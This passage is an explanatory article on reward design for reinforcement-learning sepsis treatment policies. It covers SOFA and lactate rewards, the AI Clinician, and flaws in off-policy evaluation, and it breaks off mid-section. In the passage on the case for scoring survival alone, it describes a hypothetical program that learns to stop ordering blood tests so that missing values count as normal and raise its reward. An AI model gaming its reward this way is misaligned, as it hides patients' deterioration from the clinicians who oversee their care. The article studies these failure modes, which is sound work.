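# Intermediate rewards in clinical reinforcement learning: penalising worsening organ function as well as death

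## How a treatment policy is learned from hospital records, and what the markers measure

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions. A program observes a situation, picks an action, receives a number called a reward and observes what comes next. Over many rounds, it learns which choices bring the largest total reward. The method first became famous for its use in games and robots, but researchers have also tried it in medicine, including for mechanical ventilation, sepsis and schizophrenia (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018, *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*). The medical programs mostly learn from the records of patients whom doctors have already treated. They produce a policy, which is a rule that maps a patient's current state to a treatment.

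Designers have to define a good result themselves, because hospital records don't include a definition. They write it as a reward function, a formula that scores each step of a patient's course. The simplest version gives a positive score for survival or a negative score for death, once, at the end. Many designers add smaller rewards and penalties along the way for signs that organs are recovering or failing. Whether those additions are a good idea depends partly on how the learning works and partly on what the signs measure.

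Much of the work concerns sepsis. *Validation of SOFA-2 score in sepsis and exploration of its extension* gives the current definition as "life-threatening organ dysfunction caused by a dysregulated host response to infection". Septic shock is the most severe form. Even after the patient has received enough fluid, blood lactate stays high and blood pressure stays so low that the patient needs a vasopressor, a drug such as norepinephrine that raises blood pressure by narrowing blood vessels.

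### One patient in four-hour steps

An invented patient, a 68-year-old woman, arrives in intensive care with pneumonia and sepsis. The table below shows her first twelve hours. Its last column is her SOFA score, a sum of points for failing organs that runs from 0 to 24.

| Hour | Mean arterial pressure (mmHg) | Norepinephrine running (µg/kg/min) | Lactate (mmol/L) | SOFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62 | none | 4.1 | 7 |
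| 4 | 72 | 0.08 | 3.6 | 9 |
| 8 | 74 | 0.08 | 2.8 | 9 |
| 12 | 75 | none | 2.1 | 6 |

Each row is a state, which is the information the program has about her when the next decision is due. Real states have more features. Gottesman and colleagues used 47 for each of 19,275 septic patients in MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive care records, and they too worked in four-hour intervals. They then compressed the features by sorting similar measurements into clusters. Restarting the clustering from a different random point gave policies that agreed with the first one on only about 26% of treatment choices with 100 clusters, and 14% with 200.

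An action is the treatment for the next four hours. In the same study, it was a pair of doses, one of intravenous fluid and one of vasopressor. Each had five levels (none, then the four quartiles of what doctors had given), which makes 25 possible actions. At hour 0, our patient's doctors chose some fluid and a low dose of norepinephrine. The program could not choose antibiotics or any other treatment, and limiting the available actions can affect what a program recommends. When Gottesman and colleagues had a program choose only whether to intubate, it recommended intubation noticeably more often than clinicians did, apparently because that was the only treatment it could recommend for patients who needed more care. The excess disappeared once fluids and vasopressors were added to the available actions.

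A policy, written π(a|s), gives the probability of each action a in each state s. The records show the doctors' own policy, which is how often they chose each of the 25 actions for patients in a given state.

The program then needs a number to maximise. It is the return, the sum of all rewards from the first step to the last, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^{t} r_t$$

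Here r_t is the reward at step t. Suppose the reward is +100 if the patient survives, −100 if she dies, and zero at every earlier step, with γ = 0.95. If our patient survives and the +100 lies thirteen steps ahead, it is worth 0.95¹³ × 100, or about 51, at hour 0. If she had recovered in six steps, it would have been worth about 74. So a reward based only on survival still mildly favours shorter stays among survivors. Among patients who die, it favours longer stays, because discounting shrinks the penalty for a later death.

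The Q-value of an action, Q(s, a), is the return one can expect from taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. If the program knew the true Q-values of the best policy it would be finished, because that policy just picks the action with the highest one. The usual way to estimate them is Q-learning, which Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, set out as a repeated correction:

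$$Q(s_t,a_t) \leftarrow Q(s_t,a_t) + \alpha\left[r_t + \gamma \max_a Q(s_{t+1},a) - Q(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

Suppose the program's current Q-value is 30 for fluid plus low-dose norepinephrine in our patient's first state, and 40 for the best action in her second state. The reward for this step is zero, so the target is 0.95 × 40 = 38. With a learning rate α of 0.1, the estimate moves a tenth of the way to the target, from 30 to 30.8. Over many passes through thousands of records, the value of surviving spreads back from the last step of each stay to the first. Larger systems replace the table of Q-values with a neural network, but they correct it towards the same target.

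### Learning without trying anything

A program can learn a game by making bad moves and losing, but it can't be allowed to learn that way on septic patients. Medical systems therefore use offline reinforcement learning, which learns only from past records. The weak point is the "max" in the formula above, which ranges over all actions, including ones that no doctor took in that state. If the program overestimates the value of such an action, no record can correct the error. Riachi and colleagues cite work showing that this error arises even when the records come from a perfect decision-maker.

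Gottesman and colleagues based the reward on survival alone, and their learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the patients with the highest SOFA scores. Nearly all such patients receive aggressive treatment, and many of them die anyway. The records hold no comparable patients whom doctors left untreated, so the program had only bad results for treating and none for not treating, and it learned to recommend the option with no recorded results.

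Sicker patients receive more drug and die more often, so the drug looks harmful unless the state captures how sick they are. No statistical test on the records can confirm that the state captures enough to remove this confounding, and Gottesman and colleagues conclude that clinicians have to judge whether it does.

### Scoring a policy that nobody has used

Off-policy evaluation is the attempt to estimate, from past records, how such an unused policy would have performed. Most medical studies lean on importance sampling, which gives each past patient a weight according to how well her actual treatment matches what the policy would have chosen. For patient n the weight is a product over all her steps:

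$$w_n = \prod_{t} \frac{\pi_e(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

The numerator is the probability that the new policy would have given the treatment she received, and the denominator is the probability that doctors would. Plain importance sampling multiplies each return by its weight and divides by the number of patients. Weighted importance sampling (WIS) divides by the sum of the weights instead:

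$$\hat V_{WIS} = \frac{\sum_n w_n G_n}{\sum_n w_n}$$

Three invented patients with two decisions each, and no discounting, are enough to see the difference.

| Patient | New policy's probabilities | Doctors' probabilities | Weight | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9, 0.8 | 0.3, 0.4 | 3 × 2 = 6 | +100 |
| B | 0.1, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 | −100 |
| C | 0.2, 0.4 | 0.4, 0.5 | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 | +100 |

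The weighted returns sum to 600 − 20 + 40 = 620. Plain importance sampling divides this by the number of patients, 3, and gives an estimate of 207, which is impossible because no patient can score above 100. WIS divides by the total weight, 6.6, and gives 94. That is possible, but patient A carries 91% of the weight, so the estimate would have been −88 if she had died.

Much the same happens with real data. The policies being evaluated are often deterministic, which means that in each state they give every action but one a probability of zero. If the doctors and the policy disagree at even one step of a stay, that patient's weight is zero. If they agreed independently at 60% of steps, about 13% of four-step stays would keep a non-zero weight, but only about one thirteen-step stay in 800. Gottesman and colleagues had 3,855 patients in their test set, and on average only 25 of them had a non-zero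 weight under the learned policy. Those 25 were also untypical, with stays averaging 3.7 steps, against 13 for the whole group. Even under a policy that always chose the doctors' most common action, only 167 patients had a non-zero weight on average.

The selection can make a bad policy look good. In the same data, a policy of never giving fluids or vasopressors came out best under one weighted estimator, because the estimator could keep only patients who had needed neither. Estimates from a fitted model of the disease avoid the shortage of patients, but they were too high. Gottesman and colleagues calculate that, with rewards of ±100, γ = 0.95, stays of 13 steps and 21% mortality, the doctors' care should score about 30. The model-based estimate for the learned policy was around 70, although a policy under which nobody died would score only about 50.

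Some studies use a simpler check, plotting mortality against the gap between the dose a patient received and the dose the policy recommends. The curve is usually a U with its lowest point at zero, but this does not show that following the policy saves lives. Gottesman and colleagues found U-shapes for a random policy and a never-treat policy too, and for vasopressors the three curves were indistinguishable. Almost any policy reproduces this pattern because sicker patients get larger doses and most dose levels lie very close to zero.

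All these scores are in units of reward, which the designer chooses. With the same patients, treatment and deaths, the doctors' score of about 30 would be 58 without the discount, or 0.3 if the rewards were ±1 instead of ±100. Adding rewards for better organ function would change the score again, and would let a policy raise its score without saving any more patients. So if one policy scores 70 under its own reward function and another scores 40 under a different one, the scores don't show which policy is better. A fair comparison has to score both on the same scale, preferably one that is easy to interpret, such as estimated mortality.

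### Why add rewards before the end

A terminal reward comes once, at the end of the record. Its great advantage is that it rewards survival, which everybody wants. But our patient's doctors made thirteen decisions, and the program receives only one reward for all of them. It must then work out which decisions caused the outcome, a hard problem known as credit assignment. Riachi and colleagues add that a survival-only reward needs more data to learn from and cannot express secondary aims such as a shorter stay or a lower cost.

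An intermediate reward is computed from health markers at each step before the last, so the program gets feedback within four hours on whether something improved. Intermediate rewards also make evaluation easier, because some estimators weight each reward only by the decisions that came before it. A reward at the second step then counts if the clinicians' first two decisions match the policy's, whereas a terminal reward requires all thirteen to match. More patients therefore count towards the estimate. But the estimate now partly measures markers, and Gottesman and colleagues warn that short-term goals, such as a particular blood pressure, may not correlate strongly with survival. A marker used this way is a surrogate for an outcome that patients care about, and the reward is only useful to the extent that the marker tracks that outcome.

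### The SOFA score

SOFA stands for Sequential Organ Failure Assessment. According to Moreno, Rhodes and colleagues (2023), in *The Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) Score*, a working group of the European Society of Intensive Care Medicine developed it at a consensus conference in Versailles in 1994 and published it in 1996. They wanted a simple description of how organs fare over time, something a hospital could repeat at least once a day. They did not set out to predict death and supplied no equation for doing so. Each of six organ systems gets 0 to 4 points:

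| System | Measurement | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lungs | Oxygen pressure in arterial blood ÷ fraction of oxygen breathed in (mmHg) | >400 | ≤400 | ≤300 | ≤200, with respiratory support | ≤100, with respiratory support |
| Clotting | Platelets (thousands per mm³) | >150 | ≤150 | ≤100 | ≤50 | ≤20 |
| Liver | Bilirubin (mg/dL) | <1.2 | 1.2–1.9 | 2.0–5.9 | 6.0–11.9 | >12.0 |
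| Circulation | Mean arterial pressure, or drug dose (µg/kg/min) | No hypotension | Pressure <70 mmHg | Dopamine ≤5, or any dobutamine | Dopamine >5, or epinephrine or norepinephrine ≤0.1 | Dopamine >15, or epinephrine or norepinephrine >0.1 |
| Brain | Glasgow Coma Scale (15 is fully alert) | 15 | 13–14 | 10–12 | 6–9 | <6 |
| Kidneys | Creatinine (mg/dL), or urine per day | <1.2 | 1.2–1.9 | 2.0–3.4 | 3.5–4.9, or <500 ml | >5.0, or <200 ml |

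Our patient's 9 points at hour 4 consist of 2 for an oxygen ratio of 250, 1 for platelets of 140, 0 for a normal bilirubin, 3 for norepinephrine at 0.08, 1 for slight drowsiness and 2 for a creatinine of 2.1. The circulation row differs from the others because from 2 points upwards it records the drugs doctors are giving. Her score therefore rose from 7 to 9 while her blood pressure recovered, and a reward that penalises the score would treat that rise as a deterioration. The score's designers wanted variables that were independent of therapy, but Moreno and colleagues concede that this may not be possible for the heart and lungs.

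Missing values are another problem in computing SOFA automatically. Bilirubin is the value most often missing, usually because the clinician assumes it is normal, and the original rule is to count missing values as normal. This is reasonable at the bedside, but in a reward function it means that an untested organ is scored as healthy.

The thresholds in the table came from expert consensus, not from a fit to patient outcomes. Dueñas-Ruiz, Manzano Nieves and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Recalibration of a Sequential Organ Failure Assessment–Derived Score*, point out that the scheme implicitly treats the steps as equal, so going from 0 to 1 on the liver counts as much as going from 3 to 4 on the circulation. They instead derived the thresholds and points from data on 14,848 patients. Their version was better than a standard SOFA-like score at distinguishing patients who died in intensive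 care from those who survived, with an area under the curve of 0.811 against 0.751 (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect). They used a SOFA-like score rather than SOFA itself because they could not harmonise drug doses between hospitals and had to simplify the circulation row. Still, the result suggests that weighting the steps equally is a convenience, and a reward of a fixed amount per SOFA point uses the same equal weighting.

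The abstract by Dueñas-Ruiz and colleagues also states that nobody re-estimated the 1996 thresholds from outcome data. That was fair until Ranzani, Singer and colleagues published a revision in *Development and Validation of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA)-2 Score* (2025), which they had checked against 3.34 million intensive care admissions in nine countries. Experts still made the final decisions, and they put their concept of organ failure ahead of prediction where the two conflicted. Dueñas-Ruiz and colleagues acknowledge the revision in their introduction.

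SOFA-2 keeps the six systems and the maximum total of 24. The oxygen thresholds drop to 300, 225, 150 and 75, and platelets now score 4 points at 50 instead of 20. Dialysis scores 4 for the kidneys, and drug treatment for delirium scores at least 1 for the brain. The changes to the circulation score matter most for treatment policies. SOFA-2 adds the norepinephrine and epinephrine doses together and gives 2 points up to 0.2 µg/kg/min, 3 up to 0.4 and 4 above that. It also counts vasopressin and other vasopressors for the first time. The score therefore still rises with drug dose, but less steeply. When the norepinephrine started, our patient's total would have risen from 6 to 7 under SOFA-2, compared with 7 to 9 under the old score.

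In a US database of 289,000 patients, 49% had the same total under both versions, 40% scored lower under SOFA-2 and 11% scored higher. SOFA-2 predicted death about as well as the old score (0.79 against 0.77). Researchers commonly identify sepsis as an infection plus at least 2 SOFA points, as *Does SOFA-2 improve mortality prediction in sepsis?* (Deveci, Boran and colleagues, 2026) does, so the revision can also change which records a program learns from. In *Impact of the updated SOFA-2 score on sepsis diagnosis and prognosis*, 33,701 patients counted as septic under both versions, and the diagnosis came earlier with SOFA-2 in 23% of them and later in 16%. Ranzani and colleagues set their thresholds on data from the first day in intensive care and allow that others might suit later days better, but a program that scores every step uses the same thresholds on all days.

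### Lactate

Cells produce lactate when they break down glucose faster than they can burn the product with oxygen, so it rises when tissues run short of oxygen. Doctors therefore watch it in shock, and a fall during early treatment generally means that the patient is responding. Lactate is not part of SOFA. Moreno and colleagues had suggested adding it to the circulation row, but the final SOFA-2 table omits it.

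Lactate can also rise for reasons other than a lack of oxygen. The liver clears most of the body's lactate, so when the liver fails, lactate builds up even if production is normal. Drugs can raise it too. Epinephrine, a vasopressor used to treat shock, speeds up the breakdown of glucose in muscle that has plenty of oxygen, so a treatment for shock can raise the marker of shock. Metformin, a common diabetes drug, can also raise lactate. Moreno and colleagues add that lactate changes rather slowly and may stay high after apparently adequate treatment. Because of this delay, a program that scores each four-hour step by the next lactate value assigns some of the credit or blame to the wrong decision.

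### Level and change

A reward can use a marker's level (lactate is 3.6) or its change (lactate fell by 0.5), and the two can conflict. If a man's lactate stays at 8.0 for two days, a reward for level penalises him at every step, but a reward for change gives him no penalty, the same as a man whose lactate stays at a healthy 1.0. If the first man's lactate then falls to 6.0, the reward for change is good, even though his level still indicates that he is gravely ill.

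The level of organ failure over a stay carries information about the risk of death. Ranzani and colleagues found that a patient's average SOFA-2 over the stay predicted death better than the worst single day (0.87 against 0.84). But level also reflects how ill the patient was on arrival, which treatment in the unit could not have changed. This does no harm if patients in the same state are equally ill, because the program compares actions within a state. However, a state may be one of a hundred coarse clusters, and the sicker patients within a cluster get more drug, so the program wrongly attributes their high levels to the drug. A penalty on level also accumulates with every step, so a long recovery can be penalised more than a quick death unless the terminal penalty is large enough.

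Rewarding change mostly avoids that. Before discounting, the changes over a stay add up to the difference between the first value and the last, whatever happened in between. For our patient's lactate in the first twelve hours, that is a fall of 2.0. However, a reward for change doesn't reflect how long she spent at the bad values. It is also more sensitive to noise, since a single odd blood sample produces a large false worsening and then a large false recovery.

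## The AI Clinician: rewarding only survival at 90 days

The AI Clinician, the best-known sepsis policy learned by reinforcement learning, was rewarded only for survival. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) presented it in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. It recommended doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressor every four hours. Many later researchers have borrowed its set-up or criticised it.

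### How it worked and what it scored

The training data came from MIMIC-III, which covers a single teaching hospital in Boston. The team took 17,083 admissions with sepsis and divided up to 72 hours of each, around the onset of sepsis, into four-hour steps with 48 variables. A clustering algorithm assigned every step to one of 750 states. Two further states marked the end of a record, one for patients who lived and one for those who died. The 25 actions were of the same kind as in the study by Gottesman and colleagues.

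Next, the team estimated transition probabilities by counting. If 40 patients in some state received a given pair of doses, and 10 of them were in state 312 four hours later, the estimated probability of that move is 0.25. The team left out treatments that doctors had given fewer than five times in a state. They then used policy iteration to compute the best policy from the counts. This method starts with a random policy, calculates the value of every state under it, switches each state to the action with the highest estimated value, and repeats until the policy stops changing.

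The only reward was terminal, +100 if the patient was alive 90 days after admission to intensive care and −100 otherwise. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a reward fourteen steps ahead keeps 87% of its value.

The team built 500 versions from different random selections of the data and kept the one with the best lower confidence limit under WIS. They then tested it on 79,073 admissions to 128 other American intensive care units, using deaths in hospital because that database did not include survival at 90 days. The median estimated value was 84.5 for the AI Clinician, against 56.9 for the doctors' actual treatment. On average, the AI Clinician recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors gave. Patients would have been on vasopressors 30% of the time instead of 17%. Mortality was lowest among patients whose doses were closest to the recommended ones and rose as doses differed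 in either direction, but a random policy can produce the same U-shaped curve.

Because the reward contains only survival, these scores can be converted into deaths. If a fraction m of patients die and records last T steps on average, the expected score is roughly

$$V \approx \gamma^{T} \times 100\,(1 - 2m)$$

The Boston records averaged 14.4 steps, and 16.4% of the test patients died in hospital. Those figures give the doctors a value of about 58, close to the team's reported 56.9. The AI Clinician's 84.5 corresponds to a mortality of about 1% under the same formula. Adjusting two treatments seems unlikely to cut sepsis deaths from 16% to 1%. The estimate probably rested on a small group of atypical patients, as Gottesman and colleagues found theirs did when they examined their own weights.

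The AI Clinician learned from about 14,000 patients, not the about 100,000 given in Wighton's announcement of the result for Imperial College London, *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients*. Most of the others were used to test it.

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, who designed the AI Clinician, told their critics in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019) that the system was "nowhere near ready" to serve as a medical device and needed prospective testing. They had released the code, and by March 2019 well over a dozen preprints had used their sepsis dataset. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) later used a model based on the AI Clinician to study whether clinicians accept such recommendations. It also cites an estimate that models of this type could cut mortality from around 13% to around 5%. But studying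 acceptance cannot show whether the recommendations save lives, and the AI Clinician's 2018 scores all came from past records.

### What a reward at the end leaves out

Two hypothetical patients arrive in the same state, with a mean arterial pressure of 58 mmHg. One gets norepinephrine immediately. The other gets it eight hours later, and her kidneys stop producing urine, so she starts dialysis at hour 20. Both records end at hour 24, and both patients are alive at 90 days.

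| Hour | Man: pressure (mmHg) and norepinephrine | Man: urine in past 4 hours (ml) | Woman: pressure (mmHg) and norepinephrine | Woman: urine in past 4 hours (ml) | Return from this step, either patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58, started | 120 | 58, none | 120 | 94.1 |
| 4 | 70, running | 150 | 55, none | 60 | 95.1 |
| 8 | 73, running | 200 | 54, started | 20 | 96.1 |
| 12 | 75, running | 220 | 67, running | 10 | 97.0 |
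| 16 | 76, stopped | 240 | 70, running | 0 | 98.0 |
| 20 | 78, none | 240 | 71, running, dialysis starts | 0 | 99.0 |

At hour 0 the +100 reward is six steps away, so the return is 0.99⁶ × 100 = 94.1. Leaving the woman untreated gets the same return as treating the man promptly. If she had died, every number in her column would have had a minus sign, including those for the sensible decisions from hour 8 onwards.

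The program averages over many patients, so one misleading record does little harm, but it needs many records to compare treatments reliably. Suppose 100 patients in this state get the drug promptly and 12 die, while another 100 wait and 15 die. The average returns are 71.6 and 65.9, a gap of less than 6. Chance typically shifts the gap between groups of this size by about 9, so the program would wrongly rank waiting above prompt treatment about one time in four.

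The AI Clinician had some protection against this because it calculated a value for every state along the way. If the delay moves the woman into a cluster where 30% of patients die, the estimated value of the delay falls, even though she survives. Deterioration therefore counts under a survival-only reward, as long as it raises the risk of death and the clusters separate patients with failing kidneys from the rest.

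More data would improve all of those estimates, but the woman's reward would still be +100, the same as the man's, even though she needed dialysis and he didn't. If two treatments led to the same number of deaths but one put twice as many survivors on dialysis, the program would rate them equally.

The penalty for death can also fall on treatment that had little to do with the death. In the Boston cohort, 11.3% of patients died in hospital and 18.9% died within 90 days, so about two in five deaths came after the patient had left hospital. The program still attaches the −100 to the end of a record that covers about three days of fluids and vasopressors. If their records are equally long, a patient who recovers from sepsis and has a fatal heart attack on day 80 counts the same as one who dies in shock on day 3. Counting only hospital deaths would avoid this but would miss patients who die later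 from organ damage that better early treatment could have prevented.

*Trajectory Inspection* (Ji, Oberst and colleagues, 2020) describes a real patient whose death shows the problem. He had collapsed, and his doctors found pneumonia and a large tumour in his right lung. He responded quickly when they drained fluid from around the lung, and they were gradually reducing his vasopressors. Within twelve days of the end of the record the program used, he, his family and his doctors had decided against further aggressive treatment, and he died soon afterwards. His record scored −100. When Ji and colleagues simulated the learned policy from his starting state, all five simulated patients were alive at 90 days, although the policy could change only fluids and vasopressors, neither of which treats lung cancer.

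The AI Clinician's designers tried to exclude patients whose doctors had withdrawn treatment. Their filter removed patients who had received vasopressors, were off them when the record ended, and died within 24 hours of that point. This man died later than that, so the filter did not remove him. Ji and colleagues add that his doctors may already have been aiming for comfort during his stay, while the reward counted only survival.

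Adding organ scores would not necessarily help with such patients. Nanayakkara, Clermont and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying cardiovascular modelling with deep reinforcement learning*, used intermediate rewards based on SOFA as well as a terminal reward. Their policies recommended vasopressors more and more often as patients approached death. Doctors gave those patients vasopressors only about 40% of the time, and much less often in the last ten hours. Nanayakkara and colleagues attributed the difference to families' decisions to stop treatment, which appeared in neither the data nor the reward.

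### Faults that a different reward would not cure

Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, raised many objections, mostly about the data and the evaluation. They trained their own model on 5,366 MIMIC-III patients, all of whom had received both fluids and vasopressors. They also pointed out that a policy of giving no drugs scored higher than the doctors in most runs.

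In their reply, Komorowski and colleagues attributed this to the bias of WIS towards healthy, untreated patients. They argued that the AI Clinician's score cannot have the same flaw, because its recommendations are so different from giving no treatment. This doesn't follow, because the patients who happen to match a policy can be atypical whatever doses it recommends.

The designers tried to keep every patient in the estimate by softening the policy to choose the recommended action 99% of the time and any of the other 24 for the remaining 1%. If the 24 share that 1% equally, a single mismatch still divides a patient's weight by about 2,400, which nearly removes the patient from the estimate. A terminal reward makes the shortage worse, but the weighting would select atypical patients with any reward.

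The reply is more convincing on other points. Jeter and colleagues showed one patient whose blood pressure stayed near 50 for more than ten hours, along with the doses their own model suggested. One patient and a different model provide very little evidence about the AI Clinician. Komorowski and colleagues also objected to training only on patients who had received both treatments, because deciding whether to start a treatment is often the hardest part. They accepted that four-hour steps are coarse and that the program could have learned some wrong decisions.

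Ji and colleagues examined in more detail how those wrong decisions might arise. They rebuilt the system from its released code, using 20,090 admissions, and searched for states in which the policy recommended rare, aggressive treatment. They then simulated how patients would fare under the policy and compared the results with the doctors' notes.

One patient was a woman recovering well from heart bypass surgery. Her notes mentioned fluid on the lungs, and her doctors had stopped or greatly reduced her fluids and vasopressors. For her state, the policy recommended 848 ml of fluid and a vasopressor at 0.13 µg/kg/min, which would probably have increased her risk of fluid overload.

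The program recommended this treatment because it made no allowance for sample size. The doctors' most common choice in that state was 30 ml of fluid and no vasopressor. They had made it 161 times in the training data, and 148 of those patients survived. They had given the recommended treatment only 6 times, but all 6 patients survived, so the program ranked it higher. If both treatments carried the same 8% risk of death, all six patients would still survive about 60% of the time.

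This case was one of many. Ji and colleagues examined the 100 states in which the recommended action was rarest. Doctors had chosen it about 6 times per state on average, against about 155 times for their usual choice. In 99 of those states the usual choice included no vasopressor, but the policy recommended one in 87 of them, and a large dose in 49. The 100 states cover 26.2% of the recorded transitions, which could account for much of the rise in vasopressor use from 17% to 30%, although those figures come from the original model and a different database. The 2018 paper had linked the extra vasopressor to clinical research supporting early low doses, but small samples could have produced much of it.

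In their reply, Komorowski and colleagues claimed that the AI Clinician doesn't suggest treatments that doctors almost never gave. Their evidence was that in 513 of the 750 states, doctors had chosen the recommended action more than 5% of the time. In the other 237 states, nearly a third, doctors had chosen it 5% of the time or less.

Ji and colleagues also noticed that simulated stays ended too early, some after only four hours. Each record had at most 20 steps, and the designers treated the last step as the end of the stay, attaching the +100 or −100 there even if the patient was still in intensive care. But the states do not include how long the patient has been in the unit. If many critically ill patients reach the cut-off in some state, the model will often end simulated stays as soon as they reach that state, even on the first day.

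Komorowski and colleagues had checked their model by simulating 2.5 million stays. The simulated stays averaged 14.5 steps, against 14.4 in the data, and mortality was 22.5% in both. Ji and colleagues replied that averages can hide this problem. The real lengths formed a bell shape, whereas in the simulation short stays were the most common and longer ones were steadily rarer.

The reward contributed to this fault, because a terminal reward must be given at some end point and the designers chose the point where the data ended. Intermediate rewards alone would not fix it, because systems that add them usually also keep a terminal reward.

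The four-hour steps probably caused another error. Of the simulated stays that ended in survival, 52.8% ended with the patient still on a vasopressor, compared with 4.9% in the training records. Doctors normally wean patients off the drug and watch them before they leave. However, each step records only the highest dose, so a patient who needed the drug for just the first half hour of the last step appears to have left while on it. Ji and colleagues suspect that this, along with the cut-off records, led the program to treat leaving on a vasopressor as a good result.

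The states also lacked information that doctors had, such as the woman's recent surgery and the man's cancer. Leaving out this information causes confounding that no reward function can correct.

### The case for scoring survival alone

Only a few of these criticisms count against the choice of survival as the goal. Jeter and colleagues wanted more attention to short-term aims such as avoiding low blood pressure. Komorowski and colleagues agreed that low pressure matters but pointed out that nobody knows the best target, which probably differs between patients and over time. They cited trials as evidence that improving blood pressure, urine output or oxygenation can worsen long-term survival. Doctors often give extra fluid to raise blood pressure and urine output, and the excess can damage organs later. A program rewarded for improving those two measurements could learn the same habit, whereas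 a reward for survival would penalise the habit if it caused enough deaths.

Riachi and colleagues argue more generally that a reward based only on survival or death is simpler than one based on SOFA and less prone to misspecification, which means rewarding something other than what the designer intended. To reward markers, a designer has to choose which ones to include, how to score them and how much weight each gets against a death, and any of these choices can be wrong. Riachi and colleagues describe a program that also decides which tests to order. If evidence of a worsening infection lowers its reward, it may learn to stop ordering regular blood tests. SOFA would make this easy, since the usual rule counts a missing value as normal. A program can't raise a survival reward this way, because a death counts whether or not anyone tested the patient's blood.

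Rewarding only survival also lets readers check the score. The AI Clinician's 84.5 looks implausible once they convert it into deaths, and they could not do that conversion if the reward also included points for SOFA and lactate.

But a survival reward can also be misspecified. The designers had to choose 90 days and then use a different outcome for their test. They had to decide what to do about patients who no longer wanted aggressive treatment, and some of those patients stayed in the data. 90-day survival also leaves out much of what patients care about, including whether they will need dialysis.

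There is therefore a strong case for survival as the goal of treatment, but rewarding only survival leaves the credit-assignment problem unsolved. Several teams have since added intermediate rewards to address this, and some have compared the results with those of survival-only training on the same records.

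## The SOFA and lactate reward for sepsis: the formula and its arithmetic

A formula that combines SOFA and lactate became a common starting point for intermediate rewards in sepsis. It is slightly older than the AI Clinician, and Komorowski and Celi worked on both. Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues used it in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2017) to train a neural network on the records of 17,898 MIMIC-III patients, 2,315 of whom died. As in the AI Clinician, 48 features described each patient's state every four hours, and the program chose among 25 pairs of fluid and vasopressor doses. But the network worked directly on the features instead of sorting patients into clusters, and it received a reward at every step.

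### The formula and the reasons for it

For every step before the last, the reward is

$$r_t = -0.025\cdot\mathbb{1}[\text{SOFA}_{t+1}=\text{SOFA}_t>0]\;-\;0.125\,(\text{SOFA}_{t+1}-\text{SOFA}_t)\;-\;2\tanh(\text{Lac}_{t+1}-\text{Lac}_t)$$

The first term subtracts 0.025 if the SOFA score is above zero and hasn't changed. The second subtracts 0.125 for each point the score rises and adds 0.125 for each point it falls. The third also penalises a rise in lactate and rewards a fall, but passes the change through tanh, a function that barely changes small numbers and squeezes large ones towards 1 or −1. At the last step, the program gets +15 if the patient survived the intensive care stay and −15 if not.

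Raghu and colleagues chose SOFA because it summarises organ failure, and lactate because it rises when cells are short of oxygen. They used tanh because the largest lactate changes were far bigger than the average one, and they wanted to limit the lactate reward or penalty to 2 per step. They kept the other weights small so that the intermediate rewards would not outweigh the terminal one. A terminal reward of 15 also helped keep training stable. They tried several sets of weights but published results only for the set they chose, so readers can't tell how much the policy depends on that choice.

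The reward was meant to penalise high SOFA scores as well as rises, but the formula doesn't really do this. A patient whose score stays at 20 gets the same 0.025 penalty as one whose score stays at 1.

The 68-year-old woman with pneumonia, whose first twelve hours appeared earlier, would have earned the following rewards.

| Hours | SOFA | Reward for SOFA | Lactate (mmol/L) | Reward for lactate | Total |
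|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | 7 → 9 | −0.250 | 4.1 → 3.6 | +0.924 | +0.674 |
| 4 to 8 | 9 → 9 | −0.025 | 3.6 → 2.8 | +1.328 | +1.303 |
| 8 to 12 | 9 → 6 | +0.375 | 2.8 → 2.1 | +1.209 | +1.584 |

Although the reward combines SOFA and lactate, 3.46 of her 3.56 total comes from falling lactate. The SOFA terms almost cancel. The only sizeable penalty arises because her doctors started norepinephrine, and the dose counts towards her SOFA score.

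### How the team tested the policy

Raghu and colleagues relied mainly on two kinds of chart, drawn separately for steps with SOFA scores below 5, from 5 to 15, and above 15.

One figure showed how often the doctors and the network chose each pair of doses. In the two groups with lower SOFA scores, the network rarely chose a vasopressor, much like the doctors. For patients with scores above 15, the network's choices differed from the doctors', which the team attributed to a shortage of data.

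The other plotted mortality against the gap between the recommended dose and the dose given. Among patients with SOFA scores from 5 to 15, mortality was lowest where the doses agreed. This was not true for patients with scores above 15, and the team advised against relying on the policy for them. Few patients with scores below 5 died, whatever the dose. This kind of curve is weak evidence even for the middle group, as it was for the AI Clinician.

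The team also tried a doubly robust estimate, which combines importance sampling with a fitted model:

$$V_t = \hat V(s_t) + \rho_t\left[r_t + \gamma V_{t+1} - \hat Q(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

Here V̂ and Q̂ are the fitted model's predictions, and ρ is this step's factor in the importance sampling weight. The bracketed term corrects the model's prediction using what happened to the patient. But the learned policy is deterministic, so whenever the doctors chose differently, ρ is zero and only the model's prediction remains. Initial results favoured the learned policy over the doctors, but the team warned that the estimates might be unreliable and offered no statistical guarantee.

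The researchers did not train a second network with survival as the only reward, so even if the policy was good, the study could not show that the SOFA and lactate terms were the reason.

### What the weights trade against survival

The sums below are not from the paper. They apply its printed formula to invented patients, without discounting unless a discount is mentioned.

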